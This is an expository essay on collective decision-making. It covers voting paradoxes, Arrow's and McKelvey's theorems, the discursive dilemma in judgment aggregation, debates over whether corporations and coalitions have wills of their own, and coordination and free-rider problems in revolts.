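Whether the median counts as a blend depends on how each director's disappointment grows as the budget moves away from their ideal. If each director loses one unit of utility for every million between the budget and their ideal, the total loss is 21 at a budget of 3 million and 28 at 6 million, and the median gives the best equally weighted sum. If the loss grows with the square of the distance, the mean gives the best sum. A majority vote picks 3 million in both cases because the ballots do not record how much anyone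 minds. If losses are proportional to distance but the director who wants 20 million minds each million ten times as much as her colleagues do, a budget of 20 million gives the best sum, and she still loses the vote.

### Votes that go in a circle

When the options don't fall along a line, a majority may have no favourite. Ada, Ben and Cleo have money left over at their bakery, and they could spend it on a delivery van, a new oven, a second-hand oven or a pay rise for the staff.

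| | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | van | new oven | second-hand oven | pay rise |
| Ben | new oven | second-hand oven | pay rise | van |
| Cleo | pay rise | van | new oven | second-hand oven |

Ada and Cleo prefer the van to the new oven. Ada and Ben prefer the new oven to the pay rise. Ben and Cleo prefer the pay rise to the van. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, named after the eighteenth-century French philosopher who studied such votes. Majority voting gives the partnership no consistent ranking, even though each partner has a sensible one. Any of the three options could appear to be what the bakery wants most, depending on which vote comes last.

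No other voting rule removes the difficulty altogether. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if there are at least three options, any rule that turns every possible combination of members' rankings into a group ranking must break at least one of three requirements. If all the members prefer one option to another, the group should too. The group's ranking of two options should depend only on how the members rank those two. And no member should be a dictator, meaning someone whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's, whatever the others prefer. Pairwise majority voting meets all three requirements, but it does not always produce a ranking, as the bakery example shows.

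Harsanyi's weighted sum avoids Arrow's result by using how much each member wants each option, not just how each member ranks them. Black's median avoids it by allowing only preferences with a single peak along a line, which cannot form a cycle among an odd number of voters. *McKelvey–Schofield chaos theorem* notes that this guarantee does not extend to decisions with several dimensions.

A cycle can also lead to a unanimity failure. Suppose the partners vote between the new oven and the van, then between the winner and the pay rise, then between that winner and the second-hand oven. Ada and Cleo vote for the van over the new oven, Ben and Cleo for the pay rise over the van, and Ada and Ben for the second-hand oven over the pay rise. The partners buy the second-hand oven, even though all three would rather have the new one. Here they voted on whole plans and a majority backed each winner,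 whereas they opened a shop that none of them wanted because they voted separately on linked conditions.

This failure depends on the partners voting honestly at every stage without looking ahead. If Cleo knows the order of the votes, she can see that a win for the pay rise will lead to the second-hand oven, her last choice. She will therefore vote for the van, and with Ada's help it will beat the second-hand oven. If all three partners reasoned this way, they would buy the van, which at least one of them likes best. So this failure is a danger mainly for groups whose members do not know what will be voted on next, or do not trust each other to vote tactically.

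### The power of the chair

The person who decides the order of the votes can exploit cycles. Suppose a village council is deciding how to change last year's spending on roads and schools. Dana wants no change, Eli wants $40,000 more for roads and Fay wants $40,000 more for schools. Each votes for whichever proposal is closer to their ideal, measured in a straight line on a graph of road spending against school spending. The council has provisionally agreed to spend $10,000 more on each, and the chair puts three amendments to the vote.

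| Amendment | Roads | Schools | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +$29,000 | +$29,000 | Eli and Fay |
| Second | +$29,000 | −$28,000 | Dana and Eli |
| Third | −$28,000 | −$28,000 | Dana and Fay |

Nobody wanted to cut anything, but the council has now cut both budgets, and all three members prefer the original ones. To find each amendment, the chair draws a line through two members' ideals and reflects the current policy across it. Each of the two is exactly as far from the reflected point as from the current policy, so both will vote for a point slightly nearer to them, however bad it is for the third member.

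According to *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that unless some policy is a stable winner, all the policies belong to a single cycle. With more than one dimension, a stable winner requires an unusually symmetrical arrangement of voters. A chair can therefore almost always design a series of votes between pairs of options that ends at virtually any policy, including one that everybody likes less than another. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to a wide range of preferences, provided that no two voters' preferences coincide even locally.

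This would give the chair of an honest committee complete control only if he knew everybody's preferences, the voters never looked ahead, and nobody else could make proposals. If others could make proposals, Dana could undo all three amendments by moving the original budget again, and it would win by three votes to none.

Geometry also limits the chair. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller measure the room for manipulation by the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half the voters on either side. For the village council, it is the circle inside the triangle of the three ideals that touches all three sides. A winning proposal can be further from the centre of the yolk than the policy it replaces, but by at most twice the yolk's radius. If the yolk is small, the chair needs many votes to reach an extreme policy, while anybody can bring the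 policy back towards the centre in a few. Feld and colleagues conclude that plausible series of votes will probably end somewhere in the middle. This gives some support to the view that a democracy wants a rough blend of what its members want, but it doesn't predict which point in the middle the votes will reach.

Kenneth Shepsle gave another answer in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979). Real legislatures restrict who can propose what, and when. The median wish for roads is no change, and so is the median wish for schools. If the council must vote on one budget at a time, no amendment to either can win, so the council changes nothing.

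But this stable result is exactly what Dana wanted, and Eli and Fay would both prefer to spend $20,000 more on each budget. They are a majority, and only the rule against voting on both budgets together stops them. They might try to change the rule, and the cycle could reappear as a dispute over procedure. Shepsle's argument explains why parliaments do not keep moving from one policy to another, but much of the explanation depends on their rules.

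### A veto for every member

An assembly in which every member has a veto is often mute, as Hobbes found, but it avoids cycling through the same choices. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth describes a committee of two choosing pizza toppings. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. The committee accepts an exchange only if it leaves neither member worse off.

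If the committee has a plain cheese pizza and somebody offers pepperoni, it accepts. If somebody then offers to swap the pepperoni for mushrooms, the pepperoni lover refuses. If mushrooms had been offered first, the committee would have kept those, so its choice depends on the order of the offers. Its preferences have a gap between the two toppings, so it keeps whichever it has. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent person would switch for a penny and the committee would not.

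Nobody can exploit this gap by leading the pizza committee through a circle of trades, because at least one member would have to accept a loss along the way. A dealer could do this to the bakery's partners by giving them a pay rise for their van and a small fee, then a new oven for the pay rise and another fee, then the van back for the oven and a third fee. A majority would approve each deal, and the partners would end up with their old van and less money.

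Wentworth also shows the converse, that any preferences over a finite number of options that contain gaps but no cycles match those of some committee whose members all have vetoes. But a system with such preferences need not have members. A single person may refuse to exchange one job for another because she has not had time to compare them. So an observer who finds gaps in a ministry's preferences cannot infer that two factions are blocking each other.

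On Wentworth's account, a market works in a similar way. Its traders accept only exchanges that leave them no worse off, so they never simply give their wealth to each other. If a dry summer makes the irrigation firms rich, the market will later hold different investments than if a wet summer had made the umbrella makers rich, even if prices end up the same. To predict what the market will do, one therefore needs to know who got rich earlier as well as today's prices.

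Vetoes can also cause a unanimity failure. Suppose a firm has two founders, each with a veto, and their landlord offers to refurbish the office. Both want this, but the firm would first have to move into a building across town. One founder likes that building less than the present office, so she blocks the move. The other likes it more than the refurbished office, so he would block the move back. They stay in the old office, although both would prefer the refurbished one. No utility scale can describe this firm, because the building across town would need the same utility as both the old office and the refurbished one, which both founders prefer to the old.

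The founders could solve their problem by agreeing in advance to both moves. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), a sequel to Wentworth's essay, argues that groups with gaps in their preferences will tend to make such contracts until they behave like a single agent with complete preferences. If so, a group whose members hold vetoes would tend to move towards Harsanyi's weighted sum. But a critic replied in the discussion of the sequel that it assumes members judge each exchange by itself. A group using another rule could avoid such losses and keep its gaps. The founders, for instance, could approve this one pair of moves without ever deciding how to weigh one founder's convenience against the other's.

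### Groups as coalitions

Unlike a veto, a weighted sum of members' utilities may not protect them at all. The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised this problem in 2025 while developing a theory of agents as coalitions of smaller agents, an idea he had introduced in *Coalitional agency*. He imagines Alice and Bob, who both value cakes in strict proportion to their number and who merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Whoever has the larger weight gets every cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent is indifferent to who gets the cakes, so the smallest bribe could persuade it to give them all to one person. Alice and Bob could toss a coin, but an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its outcomes, and the loser would have a strong incentive to back out.

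Much of this trouble comes from the assumption about cakes. If each person's utility were the square root of the number of cakes they received, a merged agent with equal weights would divide 100 cakes evenly. Even without this change, one of Ngo's readers pointed out, Alice and Bob might agree to give all the cakes to whoever turned out to be cheaper to supply, because neither would know in advance who that was and each could expect more cake on average than from an even split. Ngo granted this but answered that the deal works only among honest people. Both would have a reason to lie about the costs beforehand, and whoever learned he would get no cake would want to leave.

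He therefore expects members to bargain over how to make decisions, and to look for a method that each of them does best by following. The classic example is the rule that one person cuts the cake and the other chooses. Members might also divide up the decisions between them or vote. For larger questions, Ngo suggests betting markets to settle what the group believes, auctions to decide whose plan it follows, and a vote on its values in which a ballot drawn at random wins. In the pollution simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues, random ballots left countries with almost no stable goals. The simulated citizens could not bargain, but Ngo hopes that members would do so before the draw, because two people who both switch to a compromise can each be better off than if they gamble on their favourites.

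Some readers objected that this is Harsanyi's sum again. If the members reach an agreement under which no member could do better without another doing worse, and can toss coins where necessary, then the agreement maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo replied with the example of a marriage in which each spouse makes some of the decisions. The spouses will sometimes work against each other. Putting one of them in charge would avoid this waste, but the other would then have to trust that spouse to go on caring about both. Myerson's captains refused to fight for a leader they could not depose for much the same reason. A group may therefore accept some waste to keep its members safe from each other, in which case it does not maximise any weighted sum of their utilities.

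Another objection is that Ngo's requirement excludes too little. Any procedure that tempts people to lie can be turned into one that rewards honesty by adding a clerk who asks each member what they really want and then tells whatever lie serves that member best. Knowing that a coalition rewards honesty would then hardly narrow down what it might do. Another critic doubts that well-run coalitions look like coalitions. A Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms, each with its own job. But it drifts and catches fish so much like a single animal that people mistake it for a jellyfish, and they can predict what it will do next without knowing that it has members.

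*Hierarchical Agency* requires a theory of such systems to treat the parts and the whole as the same kind of thing. It rejects theories in which agents vote to produce a contract, because a contract is not an agent. Harsanyi's theorem meets this requirement, since both the members and the group have utilities and beliefs, but only by assuming that they share the same beliefs. Ngo concedes that his own proposal has trouble meeting this requirement, because the members of his coalition have beliefs and goals but the procedure only turns what they submit into a decision. He hopes that the prices in the group's betting market could count as its beliefs and the results of its votes as its goals, though he describes the whole project as vague and tentative.

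## Third view: an organisation's procedures give it a will of its own

Ngo was unsure whether a procedure that turns members' submissions into decisions could give a coalition goals of its own. The philosopher Peter French had argued in 1979 that a corporation's procedures do this. He began with an advertisement in which Gulf Oil spread the blame for the energy crisis across all of society, and a newspaper columnist's reply blaming Gulf. French thought it made sense to blame a corporation as well as the people in it, because a corporation can have intentions.

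On French's account, a corporation's intentions come from its *corporate internal decision structure*, which has two parts. An organisation chart sets out who decides what and who reports to whom. Recognition rules determine which acts count as the corporation's. They may require, for instance, that the board voted at a proper meeting and that the decision fits company policy. Suppose an oil company's board votes to join a cartel. One director wants a bonus, another is afraid of the chairman, and a third owes a friend a favour. But the company's policy is to secure its long-term profits, and staff reports to the board recommended the cartel on those grounds. French would say that the company joined to secure its profits, even if none of the directors cared about those profits.

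Critics objected that companies do not make decisions in this way. Two directors may settle the matter over lunch and leave the board to ratify it. French could include the lunch in the decision structure, but the more such things he includes, the closer the structure comes to a list of what people did. The company also has a reason that its directors lack, but the directors all voted for the cartel, so his account does not show that a procedure must ever lead a group to a conclusion its members reject. A puzzle about courts comes closer to showing this.

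### The discursive dilemma

Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (*p*) and he broke it (*q*).

| | Valid contract (*p*)? | Broken (*q*)? | Liable (*p* and *q*)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

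The votes follow the same pattern as the bakery's votes on its first two conditions, where the partners' decision depended on whether they voted on the conditions or on the shop. In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) draw the more general lesson that a group that settles every question by majority can be inconsistent even when each member is consistent. A court that votes this way will hold that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he is not liable. Judges 1 and 2 form the majority on the contract, and judges 1 and 3 form the majority on the breach, so only judge 1 is in both majorities.

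This is the *discursive dilemma*. A group that follows the majority of its members on every question risks contradicting itself, so to stay consistent it must sometimes overrule a majority.

The questions need not come up at the same meeting. Suppose a political party has three factions of equal size and refuses to borrow, so it can cut taxes and raise defence spending only by cutting other spending. In January, two factions vote for lower taxes. In June, a different pair votes for more defence spending. In September, the party votes on cutting other spending. Only the faction that voted for both earlier measures supports the cuts, so they fail, and the party is left with policies it cannot carry out together.

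The dilemma matters for groups that have to act on their joint conclusions, not for every collection of people with such opinions. *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend 2013) gives the hypothetical example of a television station that asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace either *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. Two want the diving, but two want to keep *Game of Thrones* and two want to keep *Mad Men*. The problem belongs to the station, which has to choose a schedule. The viewers merely disagree, since they have no plans to do anything together. If they bought the station, the problem would become theirs.

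### Why no procedure avoids it completely

List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. They consider procedures that turn members' judgments on connected propositions into judgments for the group, where the propositions include *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" and its denial. They set out these conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the procedure works for every combination of judgments the members might hold, provided each member's own judgments are rational.
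- *Anonymity*: if two members swapped all their judgments, the group's judgments would stay the same.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.
- *Rational group judgments*: the group accepts either each proposition or its denial, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows from the propositions it has accepted.

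No procedure for two or more people can meet all these conditions, as the court's case shows. Anonymity and systematicity mean that only the number of supporters matters. "There was a valid contract", "he broke it" and "he is not liable" have two supporters each, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself, because a broken contract makes him liable. If it rejects them, it must accept that he is liable, since it has to take a side on each question. But he is liable only if there was a valid contract, which the court has rejected.

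The same argument works for any larger odd number of judges. We can add judges in pairs, one answering yes to all three questions and the other answering no to all three. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three statements, so the statements still have equal support. With an even number of judges, half may think the defendant liable and half may not. The court must then accept both verdicts or neither, and the conditions forbid either outcome.

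The proof does not depend on majority voting, so a two-thirds rule fails too, as does a rule requiring only one supporter. A companion paper, also called *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), compares the theorem with earlier results about preferences, of which Arrow's is the best known. *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2009) discusses requirements closer to Arrow's, including respect for unanimity and the absence of a dictator. Whether any procedure can meet those requirements depends on how the questions are connected.

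List and Pettit admit that systematicity is the most doubtful of their 2002 conditions. A court, for example, has no obvious reason to decide liability by the same method it uses to decide the facts.

### How groups stay consistent

Many groups do hold consistent views, and List and Pettit classify their methods by the condition each one gives up.

Universal domain matters less if the members' opinions happen to fit certain patterns. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, calls one such pattern *unidimensional alignment*. It means that the members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. If their number is odd, the person in the middle always belongs to the majority, so majority voting gives the group exactly her views, which are consistent. This resembles Black's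 result about the median voter. The three judges cannot form such a line, because each is alone in the minority on one question and all three would have to stand at one of its two ends.

A group can instead give up anonymity and let one person decide, either always or only when the votes conflict. List and Pettit think that company directors often have this role, though shareholders can revolt. The organisation's will then matches that person's on some questions, as in the first view.

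Groups can also leave some questions open. If there are *k* questions and the group accepts an answer only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support it, the group will never contradict itself. With three questions, an answer needs the support of more than two-thirds. Fewer than a third of the members then reject each accepted answer, so at least one member must accept them all, and her views are consistent. But the court would decide nothing under this rule, because no answer has more than two votes out of three. A group that requires this much agreement will often be unable to act.

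The most practical method is to give up systematicity. The group votes only on certain propositions, its *premises*, and accepts whatever follows from them. Under this rule, the court would find the defendant liable although two of its three judges think he is not.

Someone still has to choose the premises. The law does this for a court, but members of other groups may disagree about which questions come first. In the party, the order of the votes could decide this, which again gives power to whoever sets the agenda. If earlier decisions bind later ones, the votes in January and June commit the party to cutting other programmes. If it had voted on those cuts first, it would have rejected them, approved lower taxes, and then been unable to raise defence spending, even though two of its three factions want to raise it.

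Pettit thinks that letting earlier decisions bind later ones is too rigid. When a person's beliefs imply something she cannot accept, it may be sensible to give up one of them. He therefore recommends a *straw vote*, which does not bind the group. If the results conflict, the members list the possible revisions and vote on which to make. The party could abandon the tax cut, abandon the defence increase or accept the other cuts. But Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, points out that majority preferences among three or more revisions can form a Condorcet cycle, in which case this vote would not settle the matter either.

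### Accepting what every member rejects

Voting on premises can also produce a unanimity failure, as it did when the bakery added a third condition. In an example from List and Pettit, three workers who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay.

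| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

If they vote on the premises, all three pass and the company buys the guard, although every worker is against it.

The same thing can happen in a larger group. Ninety-nine workers could divide into three blocs of 33, each doubting a different premise, and every premise would pass by 66 votes to 33. Adding premises can make the majorities even more misleading. If a promotions committee has ten members and ten criteria, and each member thinks the candidate fails a different one, she passes every criterion by nine votes to one, and the committee promotes her even though none of its members would.

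But the workers may not be making a mistake. They reject the guard for incompatible reasons, much as the duellists both wanted to fight because each expected to win. Worker 1 thinks the guard would not work, but both her colleagues think it would. If all three are equally good judges of electrical equipment, and right more often than not, the majority is probably a better guide than she is. The same reasoning does not apply to the cost, because worker 3 presumably knows her own finances better than her colleagues do. How far the workers should trust a vote on the premises therefore depends on what they disagree about.

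### What a group's attitudes depend on

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit recommend giving up systematicity altogether. They also give an account of how a rational group's attitudes *supervene* on its members' attitudes, meaning that the group's cannot change unless the members' do. They argue that the group's attitude to a proposition generally depends on its members' whole sets of attitudes, and not only on what the members think of that proposition.

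When each of the three workers doubts a different premise, all three oppose buying the guard, but the company buys it because each premise passes by two votes to one. If all three doubted only that the guard would work, they would still all oppose it, but that premise would fail by three votes to none and the company would not buy it. An observer who knows only that every worker opposes the guard therefore cannot tell what the company will do.

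This is reading (b) of Bostrom's phrase "not a simple function", and the book's wording is close to his. A passage that Flanagan quotes from it says a rational group's attitudes cannot be a "majoritarian or other equally simple function" of its members' attitudes. But they are still a function of the members' attitudes and the procedure. If two companies used the same voting rule and their workers had the same opinions about all the premises, they would make the same decision about buying the guard. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List describes the foundations of group agency as "individualistic". In this theory, a group has a will of its own only in the sense that its members' views on a question don't always reveal the group's view on it.

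A party's position may depend on the opinions of people who have left it. If earlier decisions bind the party, its position in September depends on votes in January, some of them cast by people who may have resigned in March. To predict that position from individual opinions, an observer would need to know what those people thought when they voted, or at least what the minutes recorded.

*Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* questions whether a rational group needs even this looser dependence on its members' whole sets of judgments. It suggests that regular feedback between the group's rationality and some of its members' habits is probably enough. For example, a hospital could keep its visiting rules consistent because nurses look them up and report conflicting notices, even if none of the nurses had an opinion about what the visiting hours should be.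 The rules would still depend on people, but more on their habits than on their beliefs about visiting hours.

### Does the theorem refute reductionism?

In this debate, a *reductionist* thinks that a group's intentions follow from its members' attitudes by a rule, such as majority voting. List and Pettit reject reductionism, but they also deny that a group contains anything beyond its members and their organisation. On Flanagan's reconstruction of their argument, group intentions are rational, but the rules people actually use to attribute intentions to groups cannot guarantee this, so some group intentions do not come from a rule.

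Flanagan accepts the claim about rules but denies that group intentions are always rational. A prime minister can tell her spokesman what she intends, and he can report it without knowing anything about her brain. A court cannot do this, so its spokesman has to ask the judges, and their answers reveal the court's view only if he knows the rule for combining them. Flanagan concludes that any group intention we can identify must follow a rule. If the rule sometimes produces intentions that do not fit the group's beliefs, groups are sometimes irrational in that respect.

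One of his examples is *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer*, which the United States Supreme Court decided in 1949. Congress had passed a law that let citizens of Washington, D.C. sue citizens of the states in federal courts. Three justices thought Congress's power over the capital allowed this. Two others rejected that argument but thought the capital counted as a state for this purpose. The remaining four rejected both arguments. A majority therefore rejected the first argument by six to three and the second by seven to two, yet the court's decision was to uphold the law, by five to four. Justice Frankfurter, who dissented, complained that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result".

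Flanagan is right that the theorem does not refute reductionism. It rules out procedures that treat every proposition alike, but premise voting is also a rule, and we can explain why the workers bought the guard by citing that rule and their opinions. He replies that such a rule guarantees only consistency, but a rational agent would reflect on which of its conflicting views to give up. A straw vote allows this reflection, but it is also a rule if the members decide by majority which view to give up. So the main dispute, which the theorem cannot settle, is about how much reflection a group needs to count as rational.

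His claim about how we identify group intentions is less convincing. An observer can infer a central bank's inflation target from its conduct without knowing how its board votes. The observer does need a way to tell which acts are the bank's, and French's recognition rules would provide one. But a rule that makes a clerk's signature count as the bank's act does not have to combine anyone's opinions.

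### An accounting board that broke all the conditions

Other critics doubt that real groups meet the theorem's conditions. Their example is the International Accounting Standards Board, whose rules govern company accounts in over a hundred countries. Interviews with 21 people, 14 of whom had worked for the board or its predecessor, suggest that it met none of the conditions.

Two men chose all 14 of the board's original members. Warren McGregor, who served on the board, later wrote that they had picked people who were largely "of like mind", so the board was never likely to hold every possible combination of views. It still split into two camps over fair value accounting, which records assets at roughly their current market price. Supporters called their opponents "dinosaurs", and the opponents called them "space cadets". The supporters had more influence than their colleagues because of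 their forceful personalities, which violated anonymity, the condition that every member's views count equally. Some board members also wrote passages that the staff were supposed to draft independently.

The board's judgments were not always consistent either. It withdrew a proposed standard because the standard's definition of a liability conflicted with the board's general framework, while keeping another standard with a very similar definition.

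The clearest breach of systematicity came earlier. In 1995, the international body of stock-market regulators gave the board's predecessor three years to produce core standards. If it failed, it would not get the regulators' endorsement and would probably lose its authority. The predecessor copied much of the American standard on financial instruments almost word for word and, according to a former member, hardly discussed the technical content. Its members approved the text because they feared becoming irrelevant, whatever they thought of the individual provisions.

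These events are consistent with the theorem, which implies that every group must break at least one condition. But they weaken the argument that a group must be irreducible if it breaks systematicity, because an ordinary deadline was enough to make this group break it. The critics conclude that anyone who believes in groups that we cannot explain through their members should give an example.

They also concede that such an explanation may be possible only after the event. To predict the vote, an observer would have needed to know how much each member cared about technical quality and how much about the organisation's survival. It would have been easier to assume that the organisation wanted to remain the world's standard setter and would take a shortcut if necessary. But that assumption does little to show whether a group can have goals its members lack, because most members probably wanted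 the organisation to survive too.

### Who makes a group an agent?

Pettit holds that people turn themselves into a group agent by making sure their joint judgments are rational. Townsend asks who makes sure of this, since the group could do so only if it were already an agent.

Pettit answers that individuals can set up the procedures together. They have a *joint intention* to pursue a purpose when each intends that they pursue it together, each intends to play a part, each does so because they believe the others intend the same, and all of this is common knowledge. Three bakers could share such an intention to run a shop. Each can see that contradictory decisions would ruin it, so each has a reason to help set up procedures that prevent them, even before the bakery itself wants anything.

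Townsend accepts that this explains why the members feel pressure to be consistent, but he thinks it does not explain how they respond to it. A person might hope to discover a partner's affair by accident but could not plan to, because then it would not be an accident. He thinks members of a group face a similar obstacle. Someone who reasons on the group's behalf becomes part of another agent's machinery, and he argues that people cannot intend to play a part in which they no longer act for themselves. He does not think straw votes solve the problem either. Pettit says reasoning gives a person control over her own thinking, which suggests that a group holding a straw vote must already be controlling its own thinking.

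The comparison seems weak because a procedure, unlike an accident, can be planned. The founders of a chess club can knowingly adopt rules that let the others outvote any one of them. If the secretary later notices that two resolutions conflict, she can list the possible revisions and call a vote. She can do all this intentionally even if the club was not an agent beforehand.

A related worry is that a group can't choose its premises or the order of its votes unless it can already make decisions. But an outside authority can often choose for it, as the law does for a court, or the founders can agree unanimously on the first rules.

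Townsend tentatively suggests that other people help make a group an agent by treating it as one. This is plausible for firms, because suppliers who hold a firm to last year's promises give its managers a reason to keep its commitments consistent. But this can supplement Pettit's account, not replace it, since the managers still need procedures for noticing when two promises conflict.

### Are group minds fictions?

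French's opponents argued that only beings with minds can intend anything, so a corporation's intentions are a fiction. A related claim, that a firm is merely a legal fiction, is about its status in law. List and Pettit object that Hobbes's theory makes talk of group agents redundant, because the state's will is the sovereign's and we can restate everything about it in terms of individuals. They think their own theory escapes this objection.

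A sceptic can say the same about the workers. "The company wants the guard" could be shorthand for the fact that three people held certain opinions and had agreed to let their votes on the premises decide. This seems correct as an account of what exists, and List and Pettit do not claim that the company contains anything more. They make a claim about knowledge, that we will often fail to understand what a group is doing if we describe only its members.

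The pollution simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues shows how to test claims about a group's will. When countries decided by median vote, the citizens' tastes and the voting rule fully determined the level of pollution, so the countries were reducible in the ordinary sense. Treating each country as a single agent with stable goals still gave fairly good predictions, but this approach failed when a citizen drawn by lot decided. A claim about a group's will can therefore be false in a way that a novelist's account of a character's goals cannot, even when the group is nothing more than its members and their rules.

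The sceptic has a stronger case about what a procedure can do by itself. The workers' vote commits them to giving up a pay rise that all three would rather keep, but they could ignore the result, take the money and leave the guard in the shop. The company will buy the guard only if the workers go along with a decision that none of them supports, and the voting rule does not explain why they would.

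## Fourth view: there is no common will, only an equilibrium. How a state that everyone hates can last

The workers might go along with the vote because each expects the other two to. If worker 1's colleagues are going to order the guard anyway, and would stop trusting a partner who took the money instead, she loses by holding out alone. Her colleagues may be reasoning the same way. The fourth view explains everything organisations do like this. Each member chooses separately, based on what they expect the others to do, and together those choices can produce a result that no member wants.

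The economist James Buchanan defended this view in a 1954 reply to Arrow. He argued that only individuals have values, so calling a group irrational because its votes give no consistent ranking mistakenly treats the group as a being that exists apart from its members. He even saw some good in majorities that cycle, because people who lose one vote may be in the majority on a later one.

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle made a similar argument about the American legislature in his 1992 article "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'". Judges who find a law unclear often ask what Congress intended by it. Shepsle replied that Congress has no intention of its own, because hundreds of members vote for a bill for different reasons, and the wording they vote on depends on which amendments came up and in what order. Manning (2015) observes in *Inside Congress's Mind* that otherwise opposed schools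 of legal interpretation share this scepticism, at least about the difficult questions that usually reach the courts.

Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, agrees that Congress intends nothing but rejects the argument from its members' different motives. He thinks that argument relies on too simple an idea of how people act together. Two people who carry a sofa upstairs can intend to do it together even if one does it for money and the other out of friendship. So different motives do not by themselves show that Congress intends nothing.

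Congress is also a mild case, since a majority votes for each law. Bostrom's hated state supports the fourth view much more strongly, because nobody in it wants what it does.

### Why the many obey the few

Around 1550, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked why whole nations put up with a tyrant who has only two eyes and two hands, like everyone else. The tyrant relies on his subjects to serve as his spies and soldiers. La Boétie concluded that they need not even fight him, because he would fall as soon as they stopped serving.

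The Scottish philosopher David Hume began from the same puzzle in his essay *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). He wrote that the governed always have force on their side, so their governors have only opinion to support them. A tyrant's own strength does not reach far, and any further power he has must rest either on our own opinion or on "the presumed opinion of others".

La Boétie's advice leaves out the point of that last phrase. A nation cannot simply decide to stop serving, because each subject decides separately, and the best choice for each depends on what the others do. If one tax collector stays at home, the state replaces and imprisons him, but if they all do, it has no money to pay the gaolers.

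### A revolt that everyone wants

Suppose a country has 100 citizens, all of whom hate the state, and the state falls if at least 40 of them rebel. Each rebel loses 0.3, through injuries, lost wages or months in hiding. If the revolt succeeds, each rebel also gains 1, as an honour, a job or the satisfaction of having taken part. Everyone benefits equally from the end of the state, whether or not they rebelled, so we can leave that benefit out for now.

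| | Fewer than 39 others rebel | 39 or more others rebel |
|---|---|---|
| She rebels | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| She obeys | 0 | 0 |

A citizen does best by obeying if she expects everyone else to obey, and by rebelling if she expects everyone else to rebel, so universal obedience and universal revolt are both equilibria. All 100 citizens prefer the revolt, so universal obedience is a unanimity failure.

This is a *coordination problem*. Each citizen would act if enough others did, but nobody acts because they don't expect the others to. An observer can infer very little from the citizens' hatred about which equilibrium they will reach. If every citizen came to expect a revolt tomorrow, the state would fall, even though nobody's wishes had changed.

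### Letting others take the risk

The coordination problem depends on a reward that only rebels receive. In *The paradox of revolution* (1971), the economist Gordon Tullock considered what happens when the main benefit, a better government, goes to everyone.

Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024) set out a simplified version of his argument in *Revolutions and rational choice*. Let *V* be what the fall of the state is worth to a citizen and *C* what she expects rebelling to cost her. She faces one of three situations:

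- The revolt will win with or without her. She gets *V* − *C* if she joins and *V* if she stays at home.
- The two sides are so evenly matched that her joining decides the outcome. She gets *V* − *C* if she joins and 0 if she does not.
- The revolt will lose anyway. She gets −*C* if she joins and 0 if she does not.

She gains *V* from joining only if she decides the outcome, but she bears *C* either way. If *p* is her chance of deciding the outcome, she should join only if *pV* is greater than *C*. Suppose a clerk would give a year's pay to be rid of the state, and has one chance in 100,000 of deciding the outcome. Joining is then worth about a minute's pay to her, too little to justify risking prison.

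This is a *free-rider problem*, in which each person prefers that others carry the burden of securing a benefit all will share. It keeps people at home just as the coordination problem does, but people in the two situations respond differently to news that the revolt is certain to win without them. In the coordination problem, a citizen who hears this will join if rebels receive a large enough private reward, whereas Tullock's clerk will welcome the news but stay at home. A state that faces only free-riders would therefore have little reason to stop them from discussing their plans.

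Shadmehr, in *Protest Puzzles*, discusses an experiment in Hong Kong by Davide Cantoni and colleagues that found free-riding. Potential protesters who were told that others were more likely to protest became less likely to protest themselves. Most models of protest assume the opposite. Shadmehr explains the result by asking how news about others changes the chance that one person's participation decides whether the protest succeeds.

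Suppose eleven people are each deciding whether to go to a protest that needs at least three people to succeed. If one of them thinks each of the others has a 20 per cent chance of going, she has about a 30 per cent chance of making the difference. If she learns that each has a 50 per cent chance of going, her chance of making the difference falls to about 4 per cent, because enough people will probably go without her. But if the protest needs nine people, the same change raises her chance from less than 1 in 10,000 to about 4 in 100. Free-riding should therefore dominate when a movement has modest goals, as in the Hong Kong experiment, and coordination should dominate when a movement needs most of the population to overthrow a strong state.

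Shadmehr finds that, under some conditions, a state becomes more likely to fall when more people are needed to overthrow it, because citizens who would have left the work to others now think they are needed.

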